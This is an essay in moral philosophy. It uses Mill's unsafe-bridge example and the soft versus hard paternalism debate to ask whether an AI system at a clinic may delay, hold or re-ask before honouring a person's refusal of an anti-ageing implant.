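# Mill's unsafe bridge and the refusal of enhancement: may an AI delay, pause or ask again?

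## What Mill's bridge example permits

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill described a man about to step onto a bridge that will not hold him, and allowed a passer-by to grab him if there is no time to warn him. Elsewhere in the book, Mill ruled out almost all interference with a person for that person's own good, so philosophers still use the example to work out the limits of this permission. Begon, in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, calls it the most famous case in which someone may not be choosing voluntarily.

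People also decide whether to accept treatments meant to improve a healthy body, and an AI system may receive their answer. If someone refuses, does the permission to grab the walker also allow the AI to delay, pause or ask again before it accepts the refusal? Philosophers have written a great deal about the bridge but very little about this question, so any answer has to draw on arguments about poisons, seat belts and suicide.

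### The rule behind the example

Mill set out his general rule, now called the harm principle, in the first chapter. Society may exercise power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a ..." Mill wrote. Friends and officials may reason with a man who is ruining himself, or beg him to stop, but they may not compel him or make him suffer for refusing. Mill counted both legal penalties and the moral pressure of public opinion as coercion.

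The rule protects adults "in the maturity of their faculties". Mill excluded children, and also whole societies he considered backward, because he thought their people could not yet improve through free discussion. Hardly anyone would defend the second exclusion now, but it shows how much the rule depends on who decides that someone is not ready to choose.

Mill supported the rule on two grounds that can conflict. He declared utility the final test of every ethical question, and by that test a painless delay that saves someone from a bad mistake is easy to defend. But he also wrote that "over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign". Feinberg (1971), in *Legal Paternalism*, remarked how un-utilitarian that language is, since it makes meddling in a person's own affairs something like trespass, or like one state invading another. On that view, even a brief and helpful delay violates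 the person's sovereignty.

### The passage and its conditions

The bridge appears in chapter V, "Applications", in a discussion about selling poisons. Mill was asking how far the authorities may limit freedom to prevent crimes and accidents. He was wary of the power to prevent crime, because one can describe almost any freedom as making some offence easier. Accidents seemed simpler to him. If an officer "or any one else" sees a person trying to cross a bridge "which had been ascertained to be unsafe", and there is no time to warn him, they "might seize him and turn him back" without really infringing his liberty.

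Mill's example permits a passer-by to seize the man only under three conditions. Somebody must have established that the bridge is unsafe, so a passer-by's hunch is not enough. There must be no time to warn the man, because if a warning would work, the passer-by has no reason to seize him. Finally, the man must not want to fall. The passer-by cannot check this, but it is a safe guess about nearly everyone who crosses a bridge.

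Mill based the justification for stopping the man on the man's own desires. He wrote that "liberty consists in doing what one desires", and the man "does not desire to fall into the river". The man wants to reach the far bank and wrongly believes the bridge will take him there. Stopping him blocks his movement but nothing that he wants. On Mill's account this involves no real loss of freedom, so Mill did not weigh the man's safety against his freedom.

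That reasoning can be misused. J. P. Day started from this passage in *On Liberty and the Real Will* (1970), and the phrase "real will" points to an old worry in political theory. If a bystander may act on what a man really wants, against what he is visibly doing, somebody has to say what he really wants. Mill's example is safe because hardly anyone would dispute the man's desire, and he could confirm it a minute later. But an enthusiast for longer life could argue that a woman who turns down a drug against ageing does not desire to become frail, so overriding her takes nothing from her. Unlike the walker, she may have no facts wrong. She may know all about frailty and still prefer it to the drug.

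### Certainty and mere danger

Retellings of the bridge example often leave out the case Mill turned to next, in which there is "not a certainty, but only a danger of mischief". Mill wrote that only the person himself can then judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so he ought to be "only warned of the danger", not forcibly kept from it. The exceptions are a child, someone delirious, and someone too excited or absorbed to make full use of "the reflecting faculty".

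Certainty makes so much difference because a man who wants to get across has no reason to start over a bridge that is sure to collapse. If it might hold, he may have an excellent reason to try, such as a sick child on the other side. A stranger may know more than he does about the planks, but can't see that reason or say how much it is worth.

C. L. Ten made this point in his 1980 commentary on Mill, the source of The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, against people who think seat-belt laws are too trivial to object to. These people accept that a mountaineer's risks may be worth running because they admire mountaineering. They see no value in driving without a belt, so they conclude that the driver gets nothing out of it either. Ten argued that they judge both cases by their own values. People who offer enhancement are strongly tempted to do the same, because they usually think the benefit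 is obvious.

Mill's exceptions are narrower than they look because, as Szerletics points out in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity*, they depend on whether a person can reflect and judge, and not simply on age or a diagnosis of mental illness. Mill required only a "tolerable amount of common sense and experience", not perfect rationality. He feared that competent people would be judged incompetent because they were unusual. Szerletics recounts that in the England of Mill's day, a person who did "what nobody does", or failed to do "what everybody does", risked a lunacy inquiry and the loss of their property. If treatments to extend life ever become ordinary, people who refuse them will be failing to do "what everybody does", and it will be tempting to treat the refusal itself as a sign that something is wrong with them.

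Mill's two sentences do not cover every case. He did not say what to do if the bridge is certain to fall and the man hears the warning but walks on. Mill's reasoning suggests that stopping him would no longer be justified, because the passer-by can no longer assume that the man is acting against his own wishes. Mill also did not say what to do when there is only a danger and no time to shout. Taken literally, his words leave the man to take the risk, which seems harsh if the bridge has a one in two chance of falling and the man does not know the danger.

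### "Turn him back", or hold him until he knows

Mill's words were "seize him and turn him back". He did not say that the man should be held only until someone has explained the danger, or that he should then be let go. That limit comes from later readers. Ten described the seizure as a temporary restriction justified by the man's ignorance. Glod, in *Soft Paternalism*, explicitly attributes the limit to Mill, writing that we may briefly impede the man to warn him but must let him go on if he then decides to.

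This reading is natural because, if ignorance excuses the seizure, the excuse ends when the ignorance does, and Mill's next sentence leaves risks to the judgment of the person who runs them. Still, it is an inference, and not everyone draws the same one. Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, supposes that the walker speaks only Japanese, so nobody can explain the danger to him. Dworkin writes that, on one common view, we may stop him by force to find out whether he knows about the bridge, but must let him proceed if he knows and wants to kill himself.

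Glod has the bystander stop the man only long enough to tell him something, while Dworkin has the bystander stop him to find something out about him. Dworkin's pause could last much longer, and it ends only when the bystander is satisfied. Much of the disagreement about holding a refusal comes from this small difference in the pause's purpose.

Ten also considered a walker who is angry at being stopped. His anger does not make the first seizure wrong if nobody knew beforehand that he would object, but it does make any further seizure wrong. This makes the bridge example hard to use against a refusal, because the walker had said nothing when the passer-by took hold of him, while a person who refuses a treatment has already objected.

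### Paternalism and voluntariness

Mill never used the word "paternalism". Dworkin defines it as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, in order to benefit them. People disagree about whether grabbing the man at the bridge counts. If Mill was right that the man loses no real liberty, then grabbing him doesn't interfere in this sense and isn't paternalism. Some call it paternalism but consider it harmless.

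Soft paternalism is the view that such interference is justified only when the choice is not voluntary enough, or while finding out whether it is. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, includes only the first condition, defining soft paternalism as the doctrine that paternalism can be justified only when a choice is less than "substantially voluntary". The second condition comes from Feinberg. Szerletics notes that Feinberg also introduced the distinction between soft and hard paternalism, which he first called "weak" and "strong". Begon warns that some writers use "soft" differently, to mean helping people towards goals they have set for themselves.

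Hard paternalism is the view that it is sometimes permissible to override even an informed and voluntary choice for the chooser's good. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005), Arneson argues that the best principled arguments against hard paternalism fail, and holds that it can be morally acceptable and even required. The good at stake for a person may be enormous while the interference is very slight, and treating a right as absolute in such a case seems to him fanatical.

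The soft view depends on voluntariness, the degree to which a choice is informed, unforced and made with working judgment. Arneson lists what can reduce it: coercion, a mistake about a relevant fact, an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking, bad reasoning, or simple lack of thought. Few decisions are free of all of these. The only one we know of in the bridge case is the walker's mistake about the planks, which a single sentence would correct.

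### An enhancement and a refusal

An enhancement is an intervention meant to raise a person's capacities or lifespan beyond what health requires, rather than to treat a disease. Daniel Moseley and Eric Juengst, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (revised in 2025), contrast it with taking corticosteroids for an allergy, which only brings breathing back to normal. Erler and Forlini (2020), in *Neuroenhancement*, call it a tricky question whether we can reliably tell normal states from pathological ones, and someone who regards ageing as a disease would call a drug against it a treatment. But Douglas (2013), in *Enhancement, Biomedical*, names longer life as one of the main subjects of the enhancement debate, and longer life makes a good test case because so many people would want it.

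In an invented case, Ruth is fifty-five and in good health, and a clinic offers her an implant that releases a drug to slow ageing. People who start at her age live ten years longer on average, most of that time in good health. Waiting a month makes almost no difference to the benefit, but waiting ten years halves it. An AI system makes the clinic's offers, answers questions and passes instructions to the staff. Ruth tells it she does not want the implant. In a second version, she has had the implant for three years and tells the AI she wants it removed.

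Both statements are refusals. A refusal is a person's statement that they do not want an enhancement, or want one stopped or removed. Honoring a refusal means treating it as settled, by not acting on the person and by doing whatever they ask for in the refusal. In the first version, the AI only has to leave Ruth alone, but in the second it has to book a surgeon.

A hold is the time between receiving a refusal and treating it as settled. If the AI holds Ruth's first answer for a week, the offer stays open and her body stays as it was. If it holds her request for removal for a week, the drug keeps working in her all that time, though she has asked for it to stop. Re-asking is making the same offer again to someone who has already declined it. A warning tells the person a fact about the consequences of their choice that they may not know. Mill thought the law could require a warning label on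 poison without violating anyone's liberty, since the buyer "cannot wish not to know" what is in the bottle. "The implant cannot be fitted after seventy" would be a warning to Ruth if she had not heard it before, while "Are you sure you don't want the implant?" would only repeat the offer.

Ruth's situation differs from the walker's in almost every respect. There has been plenty of time to inform her, and she faces no immediate danger. Ten years is an average, so she is giving up a chance of longer life, not a certainty. The benefits of enhancements that already exist are even less certain. Erler and Forlini report only weak evidence that methylphenidate, a stimulant prescribed for attention disorders, sharpens healthy people's thinking, and students who took prescription drugs to help them study saw no improvement in their grades over four years. But Ruth may be refusing because she read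 that the drug causes cancer, when the trials found that it does not. In that case she, like the walker, is mistaken about a fact that matters to her, and the AI may be the only one in a position to notice.

May the AI delay acting on Ruth's refusal, or put the offer to her again before honoring it? The position closest to what Mill wrote about harm that is possible but not certain is that an AI able to warn her may only warn her, and must then honor her answer. A second position, which draws on Feinberg's theory of voluntary choice, is that the AI may briefly delay to check that the refusal is voluntary, and must honor it if it is. A third is that Ruth's own good can justify a longer delay, even when she knows the facts and has made up her mind.

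## The view that someone who can be warned may only be warned

The strict position starts from Mill's reason for letting the passer-by seize the walker, which is that there was no time to warn him. Ruth is talking to the AI when she refuses, so if she believes that the drug causes cancer, the AI can tell her in one sentence that the trials found otherwise. Mill's permission to use force therefore doesn't apply. Under his general rule, the AI may inform Ruth and argue with her, but it must honor her refusal once she has heard the warning.

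Mill did not discuss enhancement, so this applies his argument to a new case. Arneson once defended the general idea behind it, and in *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980) he took Mill's ban on paternalism to be absolute. Feinberg had proposed that the state may intervene temporarily to establish whether a choice is voluntary, and Arneson called Feinberg's position a "very severe hedging" of what Mill meant. Putting Ruth's refusal on hold in order to check on her would be a temporary intervention of this kind.

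Arneson had given up the absolute ban by the time Edmundson (2005) replied to him on Feinberg's behalf. Few philosophers hold it now because, as Begon explains, it forbids interfering with an adult's choices about her own life even when she is ignorant of the facts or acting under threat. Under the ban, nobody may stop the man from walking onto the rotten bridge. The strict position on Ruth avoids this result because it still lets us seize a man who cannot be warned in time. It also lets us act against anyone who threatens Ruth, since the harm principle allows society to restrain people who harm others.

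In *Between Autonomy and State Regulation*, Cohen-Almagor thinks Mill allowed a great deal of interference. He calls Mill's paternalism "elastic" and points out that Mill would have let the state forbid couples to marry if they could not support a family. Yet even he concludes that if the walker chooses to cross after a warning, we must respect that choice. He also credits Mill with Feinberg's temporary check, which would permit a hold, but Mill's bridge passage does not mention this check.

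### Advice she did not ask for

In chapter IV, Mill came close to saying what we should do about a man who hears the warning and walks on. Others may offer him advice and exhortation, or even push them on him uninvited ("obtruded on him"), but "he himself is the final judge". So the AI need not wait for Ruth to ask whether the cancer story is true. Mill would not have stopped someone who ignored the warning, because he thought the errors a person is likely to commit "against advice and warning" are far outweighed by the evil of letting others constrain him for his own good.

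He argued this partly because an ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and has the most at stake. Society has to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, or true in general but wrong about her. The ten extra years are one such presumption. The AI knows the average from the trials, but it may not know what Ruth would do with another decade or whether she wants one.

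Mill thought people owe each other help in telling better choices from worse ones, and he wished they would point out each other's faults more freely than good manners allowed. By that standard, an AI that noticed Ruth's mistake and kept quiet out of respect for her choice would fail her.

Mill held that people should generally be free to recommend whatever others are free to do, but he was less sure when the adviser makes a living from the advice. He left the case of gambling-house keepers undecided, but thought drink sellers' interest in promoting drunkenness justified the state in restricting them. The clinic also earns money if Ruth changes her mind, which is a reason to be more suspicious of its AI when it praises the implant than when it corrects a factual error.

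*Paternalistic persuasion* (2023) would narrow the permission further. It argues that doctors act paternalistically when they try to get a patient to consent to a treatment he would rather not have, and it distinguishes this from trying to convince him. Mill saw no such problem, since he listed persuasion with advice and instruction among the measures society may use. But if the paper is right, a defender of the strict position has to distinguish telling Ruth what the trials found from pressing her until she agrees. How often the AI may raise the subject again is a separate question.

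### Time as a price

Someone who favours a short hold may say that it compels nobody, because Ruth gets what she asked for a little later. Mill faced a similar argument about taxes on alcohol. He replied that a tax meant only to make drink harder to get differs from a ban "only in degree". He wrote that "every increase of cost is a prohibition" for people who cannot pay the higher price and, for those who can, a penalty for having a particular taste.

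Mill was writing about money, but his argument also applies to time. Suppose the AI holds every request for removal for a week. If Ruth is at home all month, she gets another week of a drug she no longer wants. If she is moving abroad in four days, to a place where no surgeon removes these implants, the hold prevents the removal altogether. Grill (2012), in an encyclopedia article on paternalism, notes more generally that there is no clear distinction between burdening a choice and preventing it.

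Mill accepted taxes on drink that were meant to raise revenue, because the state needs money and he thought it should first tax the goods people can best do without. He objected to taxes meant to discourage the buyer. We can sort delays the same way. Nobody is penalising Ruth if she has to wait until Thursday for the surgeon's first free appointment. But if the surgeon is free today and the AI adds three days so that she will think again, it is penalising her for her choice.

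Another of Mill's objections applies to a hold imposed on everyone. He opposed limiting the number of beer houses to reduce temptation, because this inconvenienced all their customers on account of the few who would drink too much. He thought such limits suited only a society that treated its labourers as children. If one refusal in twenty is based on a mistake, a standard hold also delays the other nineteen people.

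The argument that delay burdens the person is much weaker when Ruth is refusing an implant she has never had. A hold on that refusal may deprive her only of the knowledge that the matter is closed. To object to this hold, a defender of the strict position has to say that the decision belongs to her even when she loses almost nothing by the delay.

Mill's remarks on poison show how much an official may add to a purchase without obstructing it. He accepted a compulsory label but rejected a rule that every buyer must bring a doctor's certificate, because it would make poison "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to obtain for legitimate uses. A buyer can read a label in a moment and then decide for himself, but to get a certificate he has to find a doctor, pay for the visit and hope the doctor agrees. In Ruth's case, a line about the trial results on the screen where she gives her answer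 would be like the label, and a rule that a clinician must first certify her refusal as well considered would be like the certificate.

The comparison with labels is limited because nobody can use poison sensibly without knowing what it is, whereas Ruth might well wish not to know how frail she is likely to be at eighty. Mill's reasoning supports telling her that the cancer story is false, since her decision depends on that story, but gives much less support to reading her a forecast she has asked not to hear.

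### Why her answer settles the matter

Grill recounts that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought Mill was too optimistic in claiming that people are the best judges of their own interests. Hart argued that people neglect consequences, act on passing desires and fall for subtle manipulation. If an AI could predict better than Ruth which choice she would regret, Mill's argument from knowledge would be much weaker.

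Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, gives an argument that does not depend on Ruth knowing best. In his example, Bob has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. Bob understands the doctor's explanation that the operation's risks are minimal and its benefits substantial, but he does not think it is worth the risk and refuses. Groll assumes everyone agrees that the doctor must not operate, and asks what role Bob's refusal should play in her reasoning.

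Bob's wish might count as a very heavy consideration about what is good for him. Groll thinks this is the right way to treat the wish of a different patient, Carl, who is confused, does not grasp the risks and benefits, and believes in conspiracies about his doctor. The person deciding for Carl might still spare him the operation, because forcing it on him when he so clearly does not want it could do more harm than good. In that case Carl's wish is "substantially decisive", meaning that it outweighs everything else.

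Groll calls Bob's refusal, by contrast, "structurally decisive", meaning that it removes the question of what is good for Bob from the doctor's deliberation. Bob is in effect giving an order that only he has the authority to give. Groll contrasts this with authority about facts. I can have a reason to comply with your demand because you made it, even if I know that complying will do no good, but your making a claim gives me no reason to believe it if I know it is false.

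To show that the difference matters, Groll imagines a doctor who weighs everything up and tells Bob she has decided he should not have surgery, because he does not want it. Bob gets the outcome he wanted, but he can still object that the decision was not hers to make. The same objection counts against a hold in Ruth's case, even if the AI always does as she asked in the end. If the AI spends the week weighing her wishes against ten years of life, it has treated her answer as evidence for its own decision.

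Groll adds in a note that the doctor may still try to change Bob's mind. His view therefore fits Mill's advice well: the AI may argue with Ruth as long as it respects her refusal even if she loses the argument. Van Oosterum groups Groll with the philosophers David Enoch and Parry as defenders of an "exclusionary strategy" against paternalism, which holds that the would-be helper must disregard certain reasons.

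In the version where Ruth wants the implant removed, she needs somebody's help, so a clinic might say that it is only withholding its own services, which it is free to do. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, considers a case with the same structure. Fatima loves loud concerts and has ignored her doctors' warnings that she may go deaf within a year. She can get to tonight's concert only in her friend Rob's car, so Rob hides his keys. Because the keys are his, he violates none of her property rights. Groll argues that Rob still wrongs her, because competent people have a right to be the only ones who act solely or overridingly for their own good. On this view, the clinic may delay Ruth's operation because an emergency has taken the operating theatre, but not just because it thinks she would be better off keeping the implant.

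That right is controversial. *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights* (2022) argues that Groll has misidentified the right that competent adults have. Groll's earlier paper also leaves a gap in the strict position. He asks why it should be wrong to intervene when the helper is justified in believing that a capable person is about to choose badly. He calls this a hard question, says an answer would require an account of what makes autonomy valuable, and leaves it for another time. The example of Bob makes it very plausible that a competent refusal settles the matter, but the paper doesn't give a full argument for that claim.

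### Refusals made in haste

Mill's exception for people too excited or absorbed to reflect could still permit a hold. Suppose Ruth refuses within ten seconds, just after a quarrel with her daughter about growing old. A defender of the hold could say she is in the state Mill described.

But Mill was describing a person's condition, which we cannot infer from the speed of her answer. Ruth may answer in ten seconds because she made up her mind years ago, while nursing her mother. Begon quotes Arneson's later remark that a person's settled values may include a taste for impetuous decisions and a dislike of careful thought. If Ruth is like that, a quick answer is typical of her, and making her deliberate would not bring the decision closer to her values.

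The cases also differ in timing. An excited man on a weak bridge may drown before he calms down, but if Ruth turns the implant down in anger, she can come back next week, and even a month's wait would do her almost no harm. The AI can protect her without a hold by honoring her refusal at once and telling her how to reopen the matter if she ever wants to.

A furious demand for removal is harder, because it leads to an operation. If Ruth is delirious or very drunk when she makes it, one of Mill's exceptions applies and a defender of the strict position should accept a delay. But the AI needs some sign of her condition other than the refusal. Begon warns that our threshold for a competent choice may reflect our mistrust of people inclined to make certain choices. One way to test for this is to look at how the clinic treats people who say yes. If it would fit an implant after a ten-second acceptance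 from someone equally upset, it has no good reason to treat a ten-second refusal as a symptom.

### Signatures, witnesses and confirmation

The other objection comes from Mill's approval of formalities. He thought it "usual and right" for the law to require signatures and witnesses before it enforces a contract, so that there is evidence if the parties later disagree. He suggested similar rules for selling poison. The seller might have to ask what the poison was for and record the answer, along with the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, and the exact quality and quantity sold. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might also require a third person to be present. Since Mill accepted these requirements, it may seem that he could hardly object to an AI that asks Ruth to confirm her refusal.

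However, Mill defended the poison register as a guard against crime, not as a way of protecting buyers from themselves. The record would make it hard for a murderer to buy poison without leaving a trace. Cohen-Almagor discusses the register alongside the bridge, as an interference that leaves autonomy intact, but this obscures their different purposes. Ruth's refusal endangers nobody else, so the reason for the register does not apply to her.

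The formalities for contracts are a better precedent, because they partly protect the person who signs. Mill said they provide evidence that nothing in the circumstances made the contract invalid. A witness could testify, for example, that nobody forced the person to sign. A defender of the strict position can accept a confirmation step that serves the same purpose. The AI may repeat the request back to Ruth to check that she made it and that the AI understood it correctly. Mill thought his rules for poison acceptable because they would generally be "no material impediment" to buying it. A confirmation that takes a minute meets that standard, but one that Ruth can give only after a week does not. Mill's precedent also does not cover a confirmation designed to make her reconsider, because a witness to a contract attests to the decision and has no role in improving it.

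Contracts also need formalities because they bind people who may later change their minds, whereas Ruth's refusal binds her to nothing. Mill thought that people should perhaps have some freedom to withdraw from any engagement that does not concern money. This suggests that the clinic should be most careful about consent when it fits the implant, and should make it easy to ask for removal. It may impose a longer wait if Ruth requested one beforehand because, as Grill notes, interfering with someone who genuinely consents to it is not paternalism towards that person.

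The strict position is weakest when a warning does not get through. A walker who hears a shout can look down and see the rotten planks, but Ruth may hear that the trials found no cancer and not believe it, or agree politely without taking it in. Groll could stipulate that Bob understood his doctor, but the AI can't be sure that Ruth understood. The strict view still requires it to honor her refusal, though some people will then give up years of life because of a false belief that a warning failed to correct. Mill was willing to accept such errors, but someone who is not will want the AI to check whether she understood before it treats her answer as final.

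## The view that a refusal may be held briefly to check that it is voluntary

A warning can fail no matter how much time there is to give it. In Gerald Dworkin's version of the bridge example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the walker speaks only Japanese, so a soft paternalist stops him just to find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe.

An AI can translate, so Ruth is unlikely to meet this barrier, but the AI may still be unsure whether she has understood what it told her. A soft paternalist would allow the AI to hold her answer while it finds out. The main argument for this comes from Joel Feinberg, who was writing about the limits of the criminal law, so applying it to enhancement extends his view.

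### Feinberg's rule

In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, a chapter that reprints his 1971 discussion of paternalism, Feinberg rejected the view that protecting people from themselves always justifies interference, because the state could then ban whiskey and fried food. He also rejected the view that it never does, because a passer-by could not then stop a stranger from mutilating himself. He used Mill's example of the unsafe bridge to find a condition that separates acceptable interference from the rest.

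Feinberg pointed out that the officer at the bridge presumes the man wants what most people want. The presumption may be wrong, but the officer is still right to stop him long enough to warn him.

Feinberg drew from this the rule of soft paternalism, which lets the state interfere with self-harming conduct only when it is "substantially nonvoluntary", or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. He thought a man's nonvoluntary choice was "just as alien to him as the choices of someone else". If a man sprinkles arsenic on his eggs because he thinks it is salt, he has not chosen to eat poison, and taking it away is like protecting him from a poisoner. But the second part of the rule also permits interference with someone whose choice may prove voluntary, and a hold on Ruth's refusal would have to rely on that part.

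In one of Feinberg's examples, a man is about to chop off his own hand with an axe. A policeman may stop him by force, because we can presume that nobody would do this voluntarily. The man must then have a chance to rebut the presumption. A tribunal would look for evidence, from him or from anyone else, that he is calm, competent and free, and if it found enough it would have to let him go ahead. The stronger the presumption, the more elaborate the procedure and the stricter the standard of evidence. The tribunal would judge only "whether the choice really is his", not whether it was wise.

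Feinberg also imagined a patient, Mr Roe, who asks his doctor for a harmful drug. If Roe wrongly believes the drug is harmless, the state may protect him from his ignorance. If he says he wants to be harmed, the request is so odd that the state may presume something is wrong with him until he convinces a panel otherwise. Feinberg was most troubled by a Roe who admits the risk and says the pleasure is worth it. If the drug gives an hour of mild euphoria and then an agonising death, the state may presume that he is not choosing voluntarily. It may not presume this if the drug resembles nicotine and could kill him after twenty or thirty years of heavy use, because many normal people knowingly accept that risk.

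Ruth's refusal is more like smoking than like the axe. She stands to lose years at the end of her life, and many calm, well-informed people would accept that to avoid an operation, or because they do not want the years. Feinberg thought a heart patient might reasonably keep working hard at his career and risk a sudden fatal attack, though he would probably live longer if he did very little. So Ruth's refusal alone gives the AI no reason to doubt that it is voluntary.

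### How voluntary is voluntary enough

Feinberg thoroughly rewrote his essay for *Harm to Self* (1986), the third volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*. He held there that even subtle manipulation or time pressure keeps a choice from being perfectly voluntary, so he asked only that it be "voluntary enough".

Grill (2010) explains in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons* that Feinberg let this standard vary with the stakes. A choice must be more voluntary before others have to leave it alone when the harm it risks is greater, more likely or harder to undo. Feinberg wanted to keep people from suffering "harm that they have not truly chosen to suffer", and a small misunderstanding matters more when the harm is death than when it is a stained carpet.

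Grill considers this sliding scale reasonable, but calls it a compromise with consequentialism, the view that acts should be judged by their results. Feinberg held that a person's own good never justifies interfering with a choice that is voluntary enough, but on his scale that good helps determine how voluntary is enough. Grill also thinks the scale measures the wrong thing. He compares a well-planned suicide with a game of Russian roulette among five people. The suicide is five times as risky, so the scale would require the roulette players' choice to be much less voluntary before letting them go ahead. Grill finds this absurd, because he thinks the case against stopping people depends on the kind of liberty at stake and its value. Ruth's freedom to keep a device out of her body is worth more than most freedoms, and the scale does not reflect that.

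For Ruth at fifty-five, the scale sets a fairly low standard of voluntariness. Ten years of life is a large stake, but the figure is an average, and she would lose almost nothing by changing her mind next month. If the clinic fits no implants after seventy, a refusal at sixty-nine would have to be more voluntary, since she might not get another chance to accept.

Whether going without an enhancement counts as harm is also doubtful. Feinberg distinguished protecting people from self-inflicted harm from guiding them towards their own good, and he called the second the extreme version of paternalism. According to Arneson, Feinberg thought nearly everyone has a basic interest in continued life, vigour and health, but strictly speaking only up to a minimal level, and ten extra years may lie well above it. A defender of the check can reply that Ruth loses something important, whether or not we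 call it harm, if she gives up those years because of a false story about cancer, but this reply works only if she wants them.

Because Feinberg focused on criminal law, Arneson cannot find a clear answer in Feinberg's work to whether a private individual may act towards someone else for paternalistic reasons. But Feinberg objected less than Mill to lighter burdens. He thought the state might be justified in taxing cigarettes to discourage smoking, while Mill objected to taxing drink to discourage drinking, so Feinberg might also have objected less to a short delay.

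### What would start a check, and what would end it

Feinberg gave no instructions for a clinic, but his rule suggests that the AI needs a sign that something has gone wrong with this refusal before holding it. Ruth might say that the drug causes cancer, or call the implant a pacemaker. Her son might be typing the answers while she sits beside him.

The AI cannot treat a refusal as suspect just because few people refuse. Suppose one person in a hundred turns the implant down, and nine in ten of those who refuse still do so after someone has gone through the facts with them. Refusals would then be rare, but most would be voluntary. In a note to his 1971 essay, Feinberg observed that perfectly rational people can have desires that other perfectly rational people consider unreasonable, so one unreasonable desire is hardly strong evidence of general irrationality.

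The AI's questions should match the sign that prompted them. If Ruth mentions cancer, the AI can tell her what the trials found and ask her to explain it in her own words. If her son is typing, it can ask to speak to her alone. It should not make her defend her decision. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin describes a view that permits interference with mistakes about facts but not about values. On that view, we may restrain a man who jumps out of a window because he thinks he will float to the ground, but not one who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. If Ruth refuses because she thinks a good life ends at about eighty, the AI has no factual mistake to correct.

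Ruth may also know what the trials reported but not believe it. Feinberg treated medical facts as a matter for experts, and said that someone who acts on a false medical belief is acting much less than voluntarily. Applied strictly, his view would let the AI hold her refusal for as long as she distrusts the clinic. But the clinic profits from implants, so her distrust may be sensible. It seems better to end the check once she knows what the trials reported, and let her decide how far to trust them.

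A check also needs a time limit, or an AI that was never satisfied could hold Ruth's refusal indefinitely. Feinberg's tribunal stops the man from using his axe until the evidence overturns a very strong presumption that his choice is not voluntary. There is hardly any such presumption about Ruth's refusal, so if the AI is still unsure when the time runs out, it should honor her refusal. It should do the same if she won't answer its questions, because plenty of people who know what they want dislike explaining themselves.

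The AI's prediction that she will regret refusing does not justify extending the hold either. Arneson explains this part of Feinberg's view with young people who smoke because it suits their self-image, though they know that older people tend to regret having started. They are choosing voluntarily enough now, and overruling them for the sake of their older selves would take the decision away from the person entitled to make it.

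If the check shows that Ruth is confused, her refusal is not voluntary, but she has not consented either, so nobody may fit the implant. The most the AI can do is keep the offer open and help her understand it. The result is more serious if she has asked for removal, because the drug then keeps working in someone who has said she wants it to stop. Grill remarks that we sometimes overrule young teenagers for their own good, yet control over their own lives still has value for them. Control over her own life also has value for Ruth when she is confused, so her objection still matters.

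### Doctors who wait before asking

Doctors sometimes delay for similar reasons. *Temporising and respect for patient self-determination* (Lindberg, Johansson and Broström, 2018) examines doctors who wait before asking a patient about treatment, even though the patient is already capable of deciding. It doesn't discuss delay after the patient has answered, so its conclusions apply to Ruth only by analogy.

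Lindberg and colleagues' main example is the decision whether to stop dialysis, which does some of the work of failed kidneys. Without it the patient dies. If the patient is asleep, or tired from a session, nobody objects when the doctor waits. A doctor may also wait to see whether the treatment begins to help, or to let the patient learn what it is like to live with about 600 sessions in four years. Toxins in the blood can cloud the patient's thinking, so some doctors may wait until the patient is thinking more clearly. Others may wait in the hope that a later answer will better reflect the patient's deeper values. Lindberg and colleagues set aside doctors who wait simply to prevent an unwise decision.

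Lindberg and colleagues argue that delay conflicts with self-determination when it creates too great a risk that the patient will lose the chance to make the decision. The patient may lose the capacity to decide, since cognitive impairment is common after a long time on dialysis. Or circumstances may change so much that the patient faces a different decision. For example, the kidneys may decline until a kind of dialysis that once worked no longer does. Lindberg and colleagues don't say how much risk is too much, and they think reasonable people will disagree about when a decision has become a different one. They therefore advise doctors to be very cautious about waiting, but accept that a delay may sometimes be justified even when it conflicts with self-determination.

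Once Ruth has answered, she has had her chance to decide, but a hold may keep her decision from taking effect. Suppose she asks for removal, the AI holds the request for a week, and on the fourth day she has a stroke and can no longer communicate. The staff now have an instruction that the AI never treated as settled, and Ruth cannot repeat it. If we adapt the test to cover delay after an answer, it rules out any hold that carries a serious risk of leaving her decision in doubt when she can no longer confirm it.

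Asking first also removes a practical difficulty. Lindberg and colleagues note that a doctor can hardly find out how much delay a patient would accept without raising the question the doctor is postponing. The AI has already raised it, so it can ask Ruth whether she minds waiting until tomorrow.

Some of the doctors' reasons also go beyond what Feinberg allowed. He allowed interference only until it is clear that a choice is voluntary enough, but these doctors want competent patients to make better decisions. If the AI held Ruth's answer until she was in a more thoughtful mood, it would need a different justification.

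### Where to draw the line

Voluntariness comes in degrees, but soft paternalists need to draw a line. Arneson objects that they give this line enormous moral importance. They let us overrule a person's choice for her own good if it falls just below the line but not if it falls just above, though the two choices would be almost equally voluntary. Grill calls this a jump in justifiability. If a suicidal person's choice falls just below the line, the case for saving her is overwhelming, yet it may become clearly wrong to stop her once she gains one more small piece of information.

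Szerletics adds that nobody can set the line objectively, and that replacing voluntariness with autonomy or mental capacity would not solve the problem. Theories of autonomy differ over whether it depends on how a person decided or on what she decided, and some also include the relationships around her. Medical experts disagree about how to assess capacity. Whether Ruth's refusal passes might therefore depend on which theory the AI's designers used.

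Arneson also argues that Feinberg's own comparison of a person to a sovereign nation counts against the check. A nation may base its policies on demonstrable falsehoods, and its neighbours still have no right to invade and correct them. If Ruth is sovereign in that sense, she may refuse because of a false story about cancer, and nobody may delay her. Arneson says that Feinberg defends only "personal sovereignty lite". A soft paternalist can answer that asking a question is hardly an invasion. That is convincing for a two-minute check, but less so for a week-long one.

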